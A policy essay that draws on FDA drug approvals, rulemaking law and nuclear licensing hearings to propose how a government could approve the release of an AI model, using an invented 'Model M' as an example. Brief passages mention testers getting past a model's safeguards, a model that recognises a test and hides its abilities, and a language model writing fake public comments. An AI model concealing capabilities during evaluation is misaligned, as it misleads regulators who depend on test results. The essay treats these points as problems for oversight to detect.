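In nuclear licensing, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publish a safety evaluation. For each subject, such as cooling or earthquakes, it sets out what the rules require, what the applicant submitted and why the staff found it sufficient. The commission can also publish dissents. When it licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, it published with its decision the dissent of its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who voted against because he wanted a binding condition about the lessons of the Fukushima accident.

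### Eteplirsen

The FDA's approval of eteplirsen in September 2016 is an unusually well-documented case of a regulator overruling its own reviewers. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Boys with the disease lack the muscle protein dystrophin, lose the ability to walk and die young. In the roughly 13 per cent of patients who have a suitable mutation, eteplirsen is meant to make muscle cells produce a shortened form of the protein. The manufacturer, Sarepta, relied mainly on a study of 12 boys.

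The FDA could grant "accelerated approval" if the drug's effect on a substitute measure, here dystrophin, was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. In *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016), Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally have made the decision, set out exactly where officials disagreed. He accepted that dystrophin was a suitable measure and that a second study had shown a real increase. But the average rise was only 0.22 to 0.32 per cent of the normal level, and just one of the 12 boys measured gained more than 1 per cent. No regulation defined "reasonably likely". The review team unanimously opposed approving the drug on this evidence.

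An advisory committee also voted against accelerated approval, by seven to six. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled the team. She argued that regulators worry about approving a useless drug and give little thought to rejecting one that works, a mistake that mostly harms patients. Unger appealed, and Borio (2016), then the agency's acting chief scientist, reported on the appeal in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*. Woodcock told Borio's board that she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014, and that she recognised serious flaws in the main study but did not want to hold them "against the patients". The board found that Unger had received a fair hearing, but urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene experts.

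Califf let the approval stand. Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath* reported that he did so partly because he did not want a political appointee to interfere and did not consider himself qualified to decide. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reported that Borio had objected that his draft ruling played down how little dystrophin the drug produced. The FDA released the memos when it announced the approval.

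Anyone could now see that the approval rested on one contested judgement about a very small number. The documents also cast doubt on a 2013 paper that had raised families' hopes by reporting dystrophin in far more muscle fibres. Its method counted a fibre as positive however little dystrophin it contained. Califf called for the paper's retraction. According to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*, the journal's editor replied that he should send evidence of an error.

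Anthem refused to cover eteplirsen within weeks of its approval, as Fortune's *The FDA's Most Controversial Drug Approval of the Year* (2016) reported. *Patients' access to rare neuromuscular disease therapies varies across US private insurers* later found that 5 of 16 insurers with a policy on the drug did not cover it and that the other 11 added conditions beyond the FDA's label. It is hard to say how much the published reviews influenced these decisions, since the drug cost about $300,000 a year, which was reason enough for insurers to look closely.

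Publication also made it easier to compare cases. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* compares eteplirsen, which had a 12-patient study, with an earlier drug for the same disease, which the FDA rejected after three trials with 290 patients. The rival developer in the Model M case, which complains of a stricter standard, would need a similar comparison, and therefore published reasons for refusals as well as approvals.

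The approval did not change, and much of the evidence stayed confidential. Charles Seife, a journalist, sued for records about the drug's testing. The trial court's opinion, *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (S.D.N.Y. 2020), describes clinical study reports that each had a narrative of about 100 pages and thousands of pages of attachments. The Justice Department's *Seife v. FDA* (2020) lists study procedures and results among the disputed redactions. The appeals court let the FDA withhold much of what he wanted but required a likelihood of specific commercial harm, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Clinics Win Battle Over Meaning of 2016 FOIA Amendments*. Outsiders could therefore read the FDA's argument but could not fully check the data behind it.

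Publicity also did not quickly settle whether eteplirsen works. The FDA made a follow-up trial a condition of approval, with final data due by May 2021, according to Molina Healthcare's *Exondys 51 (eteplirsen)* (2016). BioPharma Dive (2025) reported that the FDA had asked only whether higher doses work better, not whether the drug slows the disease. In June 2026 Sarepta still listed eteplirsen under accelerated approval. The European Medicines Agency had recommended refusing it in 2018.

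### What exists for AI

Reports from government institutes mostly supply evidence. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after its release. The institutes had tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development before release, and the American testers got around its safeguards in most cases. The institutes did not say in the report whether either government thought the release should go ahead. Britain had said in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator and would not declare any model safe. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, covered models that anyone could already download.

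Developers' own safety reports, often called system cards, come closer to a statement of reasons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that it had added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. This explanation included a question, a threshold and an admission of uncertainty. But it covered only the company's own decision, and the company profits from the release. The refusal letters that Lurie and colleagues studied show the risk of relying on a company to explain its regulator's decision.

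California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of this reporting. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. According to a California Assembly analysis, a risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

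Observers differ on how well California can check what developers disclose under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic means of verification and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say the law empowers government bodies to verify disclosures, but also that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. California does not approve the release of a model, so it has no approval to explain, and even perfect verification would show only that a developer had described its own decision truthfully.

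None of these documents contains a government's reasons for letting a release proceed, and the American decisions of summer 2026 did not supply them either. Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The most detailed public explanation of Fable 5's return came from Anthropic, not the officials who had approved it. The White House denied that GPT-5.6's release involved any permission.

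### A statement of reasons for Model M

The eteplirsen case shows why a statement of reasons needs to specify a threshold for the evidence. In June 2016 the FDA told Sarepta that it expected to approve the drug within four business days if new data showed a "meaningful" increase in dystrophin, but it did not say how large an increase would count. The results disappointed even Woodcock, but the FDA still approved the drug.

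The example below concerns the second approval of Model M, which allows its weights to be released for download. The figures are invented, but the testing it describes has the flaws that the charity suspects.

| Part | Text of the statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | The regulator approves the release of Model M's downloadable weights. The head of biological testing made this decision and signs this statement. |
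| Question | Could someone without laboratory training remove the model's safeguards and get substantial help from it in making a dangerous pathogen? |
| Threshold | The regulator refuses approval if the model answers laboratory questions about as well as trained specialists. The exact pass mark is classified. |
| Evidence | Six testers put 200 written questions to the model with its safeguards on. It declined 120 and answered 80, getting 40 right. Specialists averaged 110 right out of 200. |
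| Reasons | The model's 40 right answers fall well short of the specialists' 110. |
| Uncertainty | The testers did not remove the safeguards, watch anyone attempt laboratory work, or check whether the model could tell that it was being tested. |
| Dissent | Two testers recommended refusal because the low score came mainly from declined questions. The head of testing overruled them because a further test would not have fitted into the 30 days. |
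| Conditions | The developer must wait 14 days after publication of this statement before releasing the weights, and must report any serious misuse it learns of. No condition can bind everyone who downloads them. |
| Withheld | The pass mark and 60 of the questions, because they could show an attacker which steps matter most. The regulator will review this after two years. |

The charity can now see that the regulator used evidence about a model with safeguards to answer a question about a model without them. Model M got half of the questions it answered right. If it did equally well on the ones it declined, it would score 100, close to the specialists' average. That estimate is rough, since the declined questions may have been harder, but the regulator has given no reason to dismiss it. The regulator's answer to the two dissenting testers discusses the schedule and does not address safety.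 An official who had to fill in this table might have noticed the problem before signing.

The 14-day wait is needed because publishing the reasons after approval, as the FDA does, would be too late if the model's weights had already been released. Other parts follow *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that every consequential AI decision have a named owner and a record of who challenged it beforehand. Anything withheld would need a stated reason and period, and a record's contents could be kept secret but its existence could not. The paper would give the public only a summary and leave the evidence with a supervisor. That protects more secrets, but the charity could not have found the flaw in Model M's test from a summary that omitted the declined questions.

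### Boilerplate and teaching to the test

Officials who expect a lawsuit may give reasons that would fit any decision, such as that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Chenery* discourages this a little, since a court need not accept reasons too vague to understand. The eteplirsen file was specific because reviewers had written their own assessments, with figures, and managers could not rewrite them afterwards. An AI regulator could likewise publish its testers' reviews along with the final statement, which might do more than *Chenery* to prevent vague reasons.

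Frank reviews carry a risk for the people who write them. During the eteplirsen dispute, the FDA received abusive letters, and one member of the review team, who spoke to Borio's board anonymously, described the meetings with patient groups as "intimidating". At least two members had left or were leaving the agency after the dispute and the outside pressure. Publication did not cause this, because the memos came out later, but reviewers who expect to be named in print may write less down. The specimen therefore gives the two testers' argument without naming them, but the official who overruled them has to sign.

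The other worry is that developers will learn from published reasons how to pass. How serious this is depends on how directly the test measures the outcome the regulator cares about. If a drug company learns that it must show that patients live longer, and then does so, the regulator has what it wanted. A company can more easily meet a substitute measure without helping patients. Unger warned that eteplirsen could set a precedent for how small a change in such a measure would be enough for approval. The FDA later gave accelerated approval to two more Sarepta drugs of the same type, Vyondys and Amondys, and BioPharma Dive reported that both missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial in 2025.

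Secrecy would probably not have prevented this, because Sarepta had learned what the FDA would accept by dealing with it directly. The same is true of AI, since the companies under review saw the American framework in draft. Keeping the criteria secret therefore does more to stop outsiders from criticising a weak test than to stop developers from preparing for it. Secrecy is more useful for individual test items, since a developer could train a model on the answers. A regulator can publish the question being tested and the threshold where security allows, hold back the current items, and release old ones once it has replaced them.

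A model may also distort its test results without any help from its developer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure becomes much less useful once models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, because the published results then describe only how the model acts during tests. The paper compares six existing arrangements for governing AI and offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis, but the problem applies to Model M. If it recognised the biology test, it could give answers that conceal its abilities, and even an accurate report of those answers would be misleading. The testers could check for this, for instance by disguising some questions as ordinary requests and comparing the results.

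## Public comment and expert hearings before approval

A statement of reasons comes after the decision, too late to improve the test it describes. If the charity learned from it that the testers had left Model M's safeguards on, the regulator would have to admit a mistake to change course. Before the decision, officials could simply repeat the test with the safeguards off. American agencies hear outsiders before a decision mainly by taking written comments on proposed rules and holding public hearings before panels of experts.

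### How notice and comment works

An agency that wants to make a rule first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Courts also expect it to disclose the studies it relies on, so that people can criticise them. Anyone may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. When the agency publishes the final rule, it must explain the rule's purpose and answer the significant comments, roughly those that would require a change if they were correct. If the final rule differs so much from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated the change, the agency must ask for comments again.

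*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the agency must respond to every comment, but courts let an agency ignore trivial comments and answer identical letters with a single response.

A court can refuse to enforce a rule if the agency ignored a serious comment on it. In 1970 the FDA ordered producers of smoked fish to heat it enough to prevent botulism. Commenters warned that the required temperature would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish smoker because the FDA had neither answered that warning nor disclosed its scientific data.

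The APA treats the grant of a licence as an individual order, so a regulator would not have to take public comments before clearing Model M alone, but it would before setting a pass mark for all models. Agencies are largely free to choose between general rules and individual orders. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency may develop policy case by case when it upheld the SEC's second *Chenery* order in 1947. An AI regulator could therefore avoid public comment by never writing its standard down as a rule.

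*Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) limits that freedom. The FDA had told food producers that it would act against corn containing more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It called the figure a non-binding policy and took no public comments on it. Consumer groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA was treating the figure as binding and should have used notice and comment. If the regulator applies the same secret pass mark to every model, the charity could make the same argument.

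### The exceptions

The APA exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Mark and Scher think rules on approving AI models could foreseeably qualify. The current American scheme makes this plausible because the National Security Agency, which designates the covered models, is part of the Defense Department.

The foreign affairs exemption could be broader still. In March 2025 the State Department published a determination by Secretary Marco Rubio that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Taken literally, the determination would cover any rule about who abroad may use a model. Judges do not have to accept it, and several courts have asked whether taking comments would have had clearly undesirable international consequences. An agency would find it hard to use the exemption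 for a rule on biological testing that applied equally to American users.

An agency may also skip public comment for "good cause", meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts say they read this exception narrowly, but they have been more willing to accept it when security is at stake. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted a rule that let the government revoke the certificates of pilots it considered security threats. Agencies had issued it in 2003 without taking comments first, more than a year after the September 2001 attacks.

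The same court was much stricter in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). The EPA had issued a rule without notice that let truck-engine makers pay a penalty to keep selling engines that broke an emissions limit. Only one company, Navistar, needed the rule. Its competitors sued, and the court struck it down. An AI regulator that rushed out a rule so that one developer could keep its launch date would be in a similar position.

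Agencies use the exceptions often. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies published no proposal for about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010. An AI regulator could describe almost any threshold as a military matter and almost any new model as an emergency. Congress could prevent this by limiting the security exception to the classified parts of a rule and by making emergency rules expire unless the regulator takes comments on them.

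### Secret drug applications and public nuclear ones

The FDA will not normally confirm that a drug application exists unless the company has already announced it, and keeps most of the data confidential until it decides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has traditionally posted reactor applications on a public docket soon after receiving them, without the proprietary and security-sensitive parts, and held meetings near the site. People with a specific objection can also ask to join the proceeding as parties.

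An outsider who objects to a pending drug can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. The FDA puts the petition on a public docket, where others can comment. Its rules give it 180 days to respond, but it can meet that deadline by replying that it has not yet reached a decision. If the FDA refuses the petition, the petitioner can challenge the refusal in court. FDA rules generally require a petition before a lawsuit. Companies have used petitions to delay competitors' drugs, so a 2007 law bars the FDA from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless public health requires it.

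A petition is a weak way to stop a product that is still under study. In 2021 a lawyer for two scientists asked the FDA to halt trials of simufilam, an Alzheimer's drug, alleging that researchers had manipulated data. The scientists had bet against shares of the drug's manufacturer, Cassava Sciences. The FDA denied the petition in February 2022, saying that the procedure does not cover requests for an investigation. Cassava later paid $40 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors. The drug failed in a large trial in 2024. A petition would help the charity even less, because the regulator has only 30 days to examine Model M.

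### Advisory committees

The FDA's other channel for outsiders is the advisory committee, a panel of experts from outside the agency. The agency relies on more than 30 of these committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Permanent members serve for several years, and the FDA adds temporary voting members with relevant expertise for particular meetings (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, 2024).

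The FDA decides whether to call an advisory committee meeting and writes the questions for discussion. Shortly before the meeting, it publishes briefing papers, which often contain trial results that nobody outside the company and the agency has seen. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their cases, and members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses the questions and usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. If the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, the law requires it to explain why it did not consult one.

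*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) uses the minutes of all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 to compare the committees' votes with what the agency did. Committees voted on new drugs at 219 of these meetings, with 149 votes in favour, 66 against and 4 ties.

| Votes on new drugs | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
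|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced. They overstate how ready the FDA was to overrule its advisers, because companies often produced new evidence in the years after a negative vote. Among drugs eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A negative vote therefore usually meant a long delay and often more data, but the agency seldom asked the committee to review the new data.

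The high rate of agreement does not prove that the committees changed many decisions. As Daval and colleagues point out, the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, or they may have predicted what it would do anyway. The FDA may also have arranged some meetings to get the answer it wanted.

### Aduhelm

The best-known case of the FDA overriding a committee is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two identically designed large trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. That October, after analysing more complete data, the company announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

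The FDA asked its committee four questions in November 2020. The first was whether the successful trial, considered alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The second was whether a smaller early study supported that claim; seven voted no and four were uncertain. The third was whether there was strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease; five voted yes and six were uncertain. The last was whether the FDA could reasonably treat the successful trial as its main evidence, given the failed one; ten voted no and one was uncertain.

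The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway on 7 June 2021, but on a basis it had not asked the committee about. It granted accelerated approval, the route it had used for eteplirsen, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. An FDA official had told the committee at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute measure of benefit. Three committee members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" and later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

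In December 2022, two House committees published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a report on their investigation into the FDA's approval of Biogen's drug. They found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, but could not establish the full number because the FDA's records were incomplete. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing paper for the advisory committee, so its members did not receive the FDA's independent view in the usual form. According to the report, the FDA considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after three weeks of review.

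The committee's vote did not stop the approval, but it gave others a public reason to distrust it. Some large hospitals declined to give the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen had priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year and sold very little of it. In January 2024 it announced it would abandon the drug and end the follow-up trial the FDA had required, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments.

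Even after approval, patients could get Aduhelm only if a doctor prescribed it and, in most cases, an insurer paid. Model M would have no such second barrier, so anyone could download its weights on the day of release, whatever an expert panel had said about them.

### What happened to the committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA chooses when to consult a committee, so it can also stop. Meetings of the human drug committees had already fallen from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Lawrence (2026) reported in STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that the agency held 14 meetings across all its committees in 2025, down from 38 the year before. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New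 Drugs*. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reports that no panel considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026.

Officials argued that the meetings were slow and costly, and that some members had conflicts of interest. But Lawrence found that several companies had asked for a meeting, and at least three said that the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then changed its mind. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a calculation by the investment bank Jefferies that the FDA went against 3 of its 7 panels in 2025, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024. In two of those three cases, the FDA granted approval after the panel had voted against it. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

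The panels returned in April 2026 to consider two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. In July, two panels met on consecutive days about products that the FDA had rejected. On 29 July, one considered deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had cancelled a meeting on it in 2025. The panel voted nine to three that the evidence was insufficient, partly because the result seemed to depend on how the company had handled data from a few patients (Rao, 2026, *The FDA AdComm Reboot*). The FDA rejected the therapy again that autumn and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

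The next day's panel disagreed with the FDA's scientists. Replimune had tested its melanoma treatment, RP1, together with an existing drug and without a comparison group, so the reviewers could not tell which of the two had shrunk the tumours. The company reported that 33.6 per cent of patients responded, while the FDA's stricter analysis gave 15.7 per cent. The panel voted ten to three that the results were meaningful, and the agency approved RP1 a week later with a response rate of 24.2 per cent on the label. Rao thinks the panel and the patients who spoke at the meeting changed the agency's mind.

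People who hoped to benefit from RP1 had a strong reason to attend and moving stories to tell. A hearing on Model M would attract its developer and customers for the same reason, but its future victims could not testify because no one yet knows who they are. An organisation like the charity would have to speak for them. Reserving seats for the public may not ensure that anyone does. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) reports on a study that found frequent links between patient and consumer representatives and organisations that receive money from the drug industry.

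Whoever chooses a panel's members can also influence the result. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that, despite a lack of substantive evidence, a panel narrowly recommended wider use in July 2026 of four peptides, a group of drugs favoured by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone had reported beforehand for the Associated Press that the panel would include people who promoted the products, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* noted that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest.

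On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced it, has since resigned, effective 4 December, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). His successor could revive the panels or drop them again.

### Whose comments change rules

Anyone can submit written comments, but companies make the most use of them. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 mostly low-profile federal rules. Businesses had sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, and the study found no similar effect for other groups.

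Much of the influence on a rule comes before the public comment period. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Industry sent about 81 per cent of the comments, and before the EPA published its proposals, industry had also been in contact with the agency more than a hundred times as often as public-interest groups had. Similarly, the companies under review read the American AI framework in draft, while the public could not. A comment period would at least let others respond, and a public log of earlier contacts would show them what they were responding to.

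Sending more letters is a poor way to influence an agency, which has to answer arguments but need not count signatures. Large campaigns are also easy to fake. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of the fakes, and a college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million.

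Language models make fake comments harder to detect because they can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho healthcare proposal and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments, and people who tried to distinguish them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

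AI can also help agencies handle large numbers of comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the EPA took three years to change one limit on fine-particle pollution and had to process 700,000 comments, and it proposes using AI to work through such large records. A regulator could have a model group the comments by argument and then have officials answer each distinct one. The regulator would not need to know whether a good argument came from a person. It should publish the groupings, though, so that the charity could check that its point was included. An AI regulator should also avoid using a model made by the developer seeking approval.

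### A yearly comment period and a panel for Model M

The regulator could take comments once a year on its thresholds, its methods and the general questions that its tests must answer. It would describe the classified pass marks without giving the numbers. Before Model M was submitted, the charity could then object to the method of testing with the safeguards on. The regulator would have to change the method or publish a reason for keeping it. In the same round, the rival developer could ask for a standard that applied equally to every company.

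Nobody can comment in advance on how testers will apply the method to a particular model, so each submission would also go to an expert panel. Federal rules normally require 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting. The regulator could announce the meeting by day 3, publish a summary of the test results on day 16 and hold the hearing on day 20. The testers, the developer, the charity and the rival would all speak, and members with security clearance could discuss the pass mark in a closed session. The regulator would have ten days left to answer the panel in its statement of reasons.

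This timetable is tight but plausible. The RP1 panel met three days before the FDA's target date, and the agency approved the treatment a week after the vote, but it had already reviewed RP1 twice. A panel on Model M could work as quickly only if its members were already appointed and knew the test methods from the yearly review. The developer would also have to accept that the public would learn of its model before launch.

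The panel should vote on the ground on which the regulator plans to approve the model. If the regulator later prefers another ground, as the FDA did with Aduhelm, it should go back to the panel. The law should require a panel for every model above the threshold, and officials who want the approval should not choose its members. A negative vote need not block approval. For online access, which the developer can switch off, a written answer from the regulator might be enough. For downloadable weights, a negative vote could postpone the release for 60 days while the testers fill the gap the panel found.

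### Is AI too fast for public comment?

Mark and Scher argue that ordinary rulemaking cannot keep up with AI. The White House office that reviews major rules may take up to 90 days before a rule is proposed and another 90 before it is final, with the comment period in between. If the regulator wants to ask ten or more developers the same questions, a separate law on government paperwork can add more than 200 days. By then, new training methods may have made the rule's thresholds obsolete. They recommend that Congress exempt AI approvals from parts of the rulemaking, White House review and paperwork requirements.

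Their figures support a narrower exemption. With a 60-day comment period, the steps take up to 240 days, including 180 for White House review. Congress could remove that review and the paperwork requirement but keep public comment. Reading and answering the comments would also take time, as the particle rule shows, but a yearly round of comments on a few thresholds would be much less work than one on a national air-quality standard.

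Some parts of a test also go out of date faster than others. Individual test items may be obsolete within months, but whether an untrained person could get substantial help in making a pathogen will remain the right question through many generations of models. The regulator could take comments on the question and the method, and let its testers replace items as needed.

If a sudden danger still required a new threshold in the middle of the year, the regulator could issue a temporary rule immediately and take comments afterwards. The GAO found that when agencies asked for comments after issuing a major rule, they failed to publish a response in roughly a third of cases. A six-month expiry date would make it harder for an AI regulator to do the same, because the threshold would lapse unless officials answered the comments and adopted it properly.

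## Taking part as a party: the nuclear licensing model

With a yearly comment period and an expert panel, the charity could tell the regulator that it was a mistake to test Model M with its safeguards on, and the regulator would have to reply. But the charity could not demand the testers' notes, and only the officials who had chosen the test would rule on its objection. A party to the proceeding has the right to demand such records and to have someone other than those officials rule on its objection. Drug approval does not let outsiders become parties, but American nuclear licensing has let them do so since 1954.

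An intervenor is an outsider whom the agency has admitted as a party. The applicant must hand over documents relevant to the intervenor's objection, and both the applicant and the agency's staff must answer it with evidence. Judges who took no part in the staff's review then decide in writing whether the objection is right. An intervenor who loses can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

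### The right to a hearing

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold a hearing if "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" asks for one, and to admit that person as a party. The right applies when the NRC grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence. An informal assurance, like those American officials gave about AI models in 2026, would not normally trigger this right.

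A licensing board, the panel of judges that hears these cases, once judged an approval by its substance rather than its form. In 2012 the San Onofre plant in California shut down after a leak revealed rapid wear in its new steam generators. The NRC dealt with a possible restart through a letter recording promises by the plant's owner, Southern California Edison. Edison then proposed to run one reactor at 70 per cent power. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that permission to do so would in substance amend the licence. A board agreed in May 2013, which made a public hearing possible. Within a month Edison closed the plant for good, citing the uncertainty. The commissioners who head the NRC later cancelled the ruling because the closure had made it moot, so other challengers can't rely on the ruling as a precedent.

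People usually prove their interest by showing that they live nearby. In reactor cases, the NRC presumes that an accident could affect anyone living within about 50 miles. An organisation can rely on a member who lives that close and has authorised it to represent them.

### What makes an objection admissible

Even a would-be intervenor who lives nearby must raise at least one admissible contention, meaning a specific and supported objection to the application. The NRC tightened its requirements for contentions in 1989, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them a year later. The commissioners have since described them as "strict by design".

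A dispute over the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey shows how these requirements work. The reactor stood inside a steel shell meant to contain radioactive material in an accident. In the 1980s the owner found that water had leaked into the sand around the base of the shell and rusted the steel. Workers removed the sand and coated the metal. In 2005 a later owner, AmerGen, applied to run the reactor for another 20 years, and six citizens' groups asked for a hearing.

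| Requirement in the NRC's rule (10 CFR 2.309) | How the groups' contention met it |
|---|---|
| State a specific issue | AmerGen had no plan to measure the thickness of the shell near its base at regular intervals. |
| Explain the basis for it | The steel had rusted there before and could do so again if water returned and the coating failed. |
| Stay within the scope of the proceeding | A renewal case covers how the owner will manage ageing parts, and the shell is one of them. |
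| Raise something material to the decision | The NRC may renew a licence only if the owner will manage that ageing adequately. |
| Give facts or expert opinion, with sources | The plant's own records documented the earlier rust. |
| Show a genuine dispute with the application | AmerGen relied on inspecting the coating, and the groups explained why that could miss thinning steel. |

New Jersey's environmental department tried to join the same proceeding with an objection about a possible aircraft attack on the plant. The board rejected it, mainly because terrorism was outside the scope of a renewal case, and a federal appeals court upheld the rejection in 2009. A board can therefore reject an objection about a serious concern even if it accepts a narrow one about measurements.

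An intervenor also cannot use a contention to challenge the NRC's general rules without a waiver. The NRC has settled some environmental questions for all licence renewals at once. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's generic analysis of severe accidents (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). Anyone who disagrees with such an analysis generally has to challenge it when the NRC adopts the rule.

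### From the licensing board to court

A licensing board normally has three judges, one a lawyer and two with technical training. They belong to the NRC but are independent of the staff who review applications. The Oyster Creek board admitted the groups' contention in February 2006. About five weeks later, AmerGen promised to measure the shell before the renewed licence began and at least every ten years after that. The board dismissed the contention because the plan now included measurements, but it let the groups file a new contention that the measurements would be too infrequent. By the time of the hearing in September 2007, AmerGen had shortened the interval to four years.

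The judges questioned most of the witnesses themselves, using suggestions from the parties. This has been the usual method since the NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) made most hearings less formal. AmerGen had to prove that its plan was adequate, and in December 2007 the board found that it had. The commissioners declined to overturn that decision in April 2009, and the NRC renewed the licence the same month. The groups then went to a federal appeals court, which ruled against them in 2011.

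The groups had lost every ruling that followed the hearing. But AmerGen, which had no programme of regular measurements at the start, ended up with a programme of measurements every four years. It made its first concession soon after the board admitted the groups as parties.

The NRC expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year, according to Gayed (2026) in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, a newsletter for investors. It expects to grant requests in about 60 per cent of those proceedings and to reach an evidentiary hearing in about a third. These forecasts are for whole proceedings rather than individual objections, and one good contention is enough for a hearing even if the board rejects twenty others. The forecasts don't cover how many intervenors win.

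Challengers rarely win outright, and some wins are later reversed. The Rockford League of Women Voters and another group challenged the quality of construction at the Byron plant in Illinois. In January 1984, with the plant nearly finished, a board refused it an operating licence because it had no confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors. The board approved the plant that October, after further evidence from a large reinspection programme.

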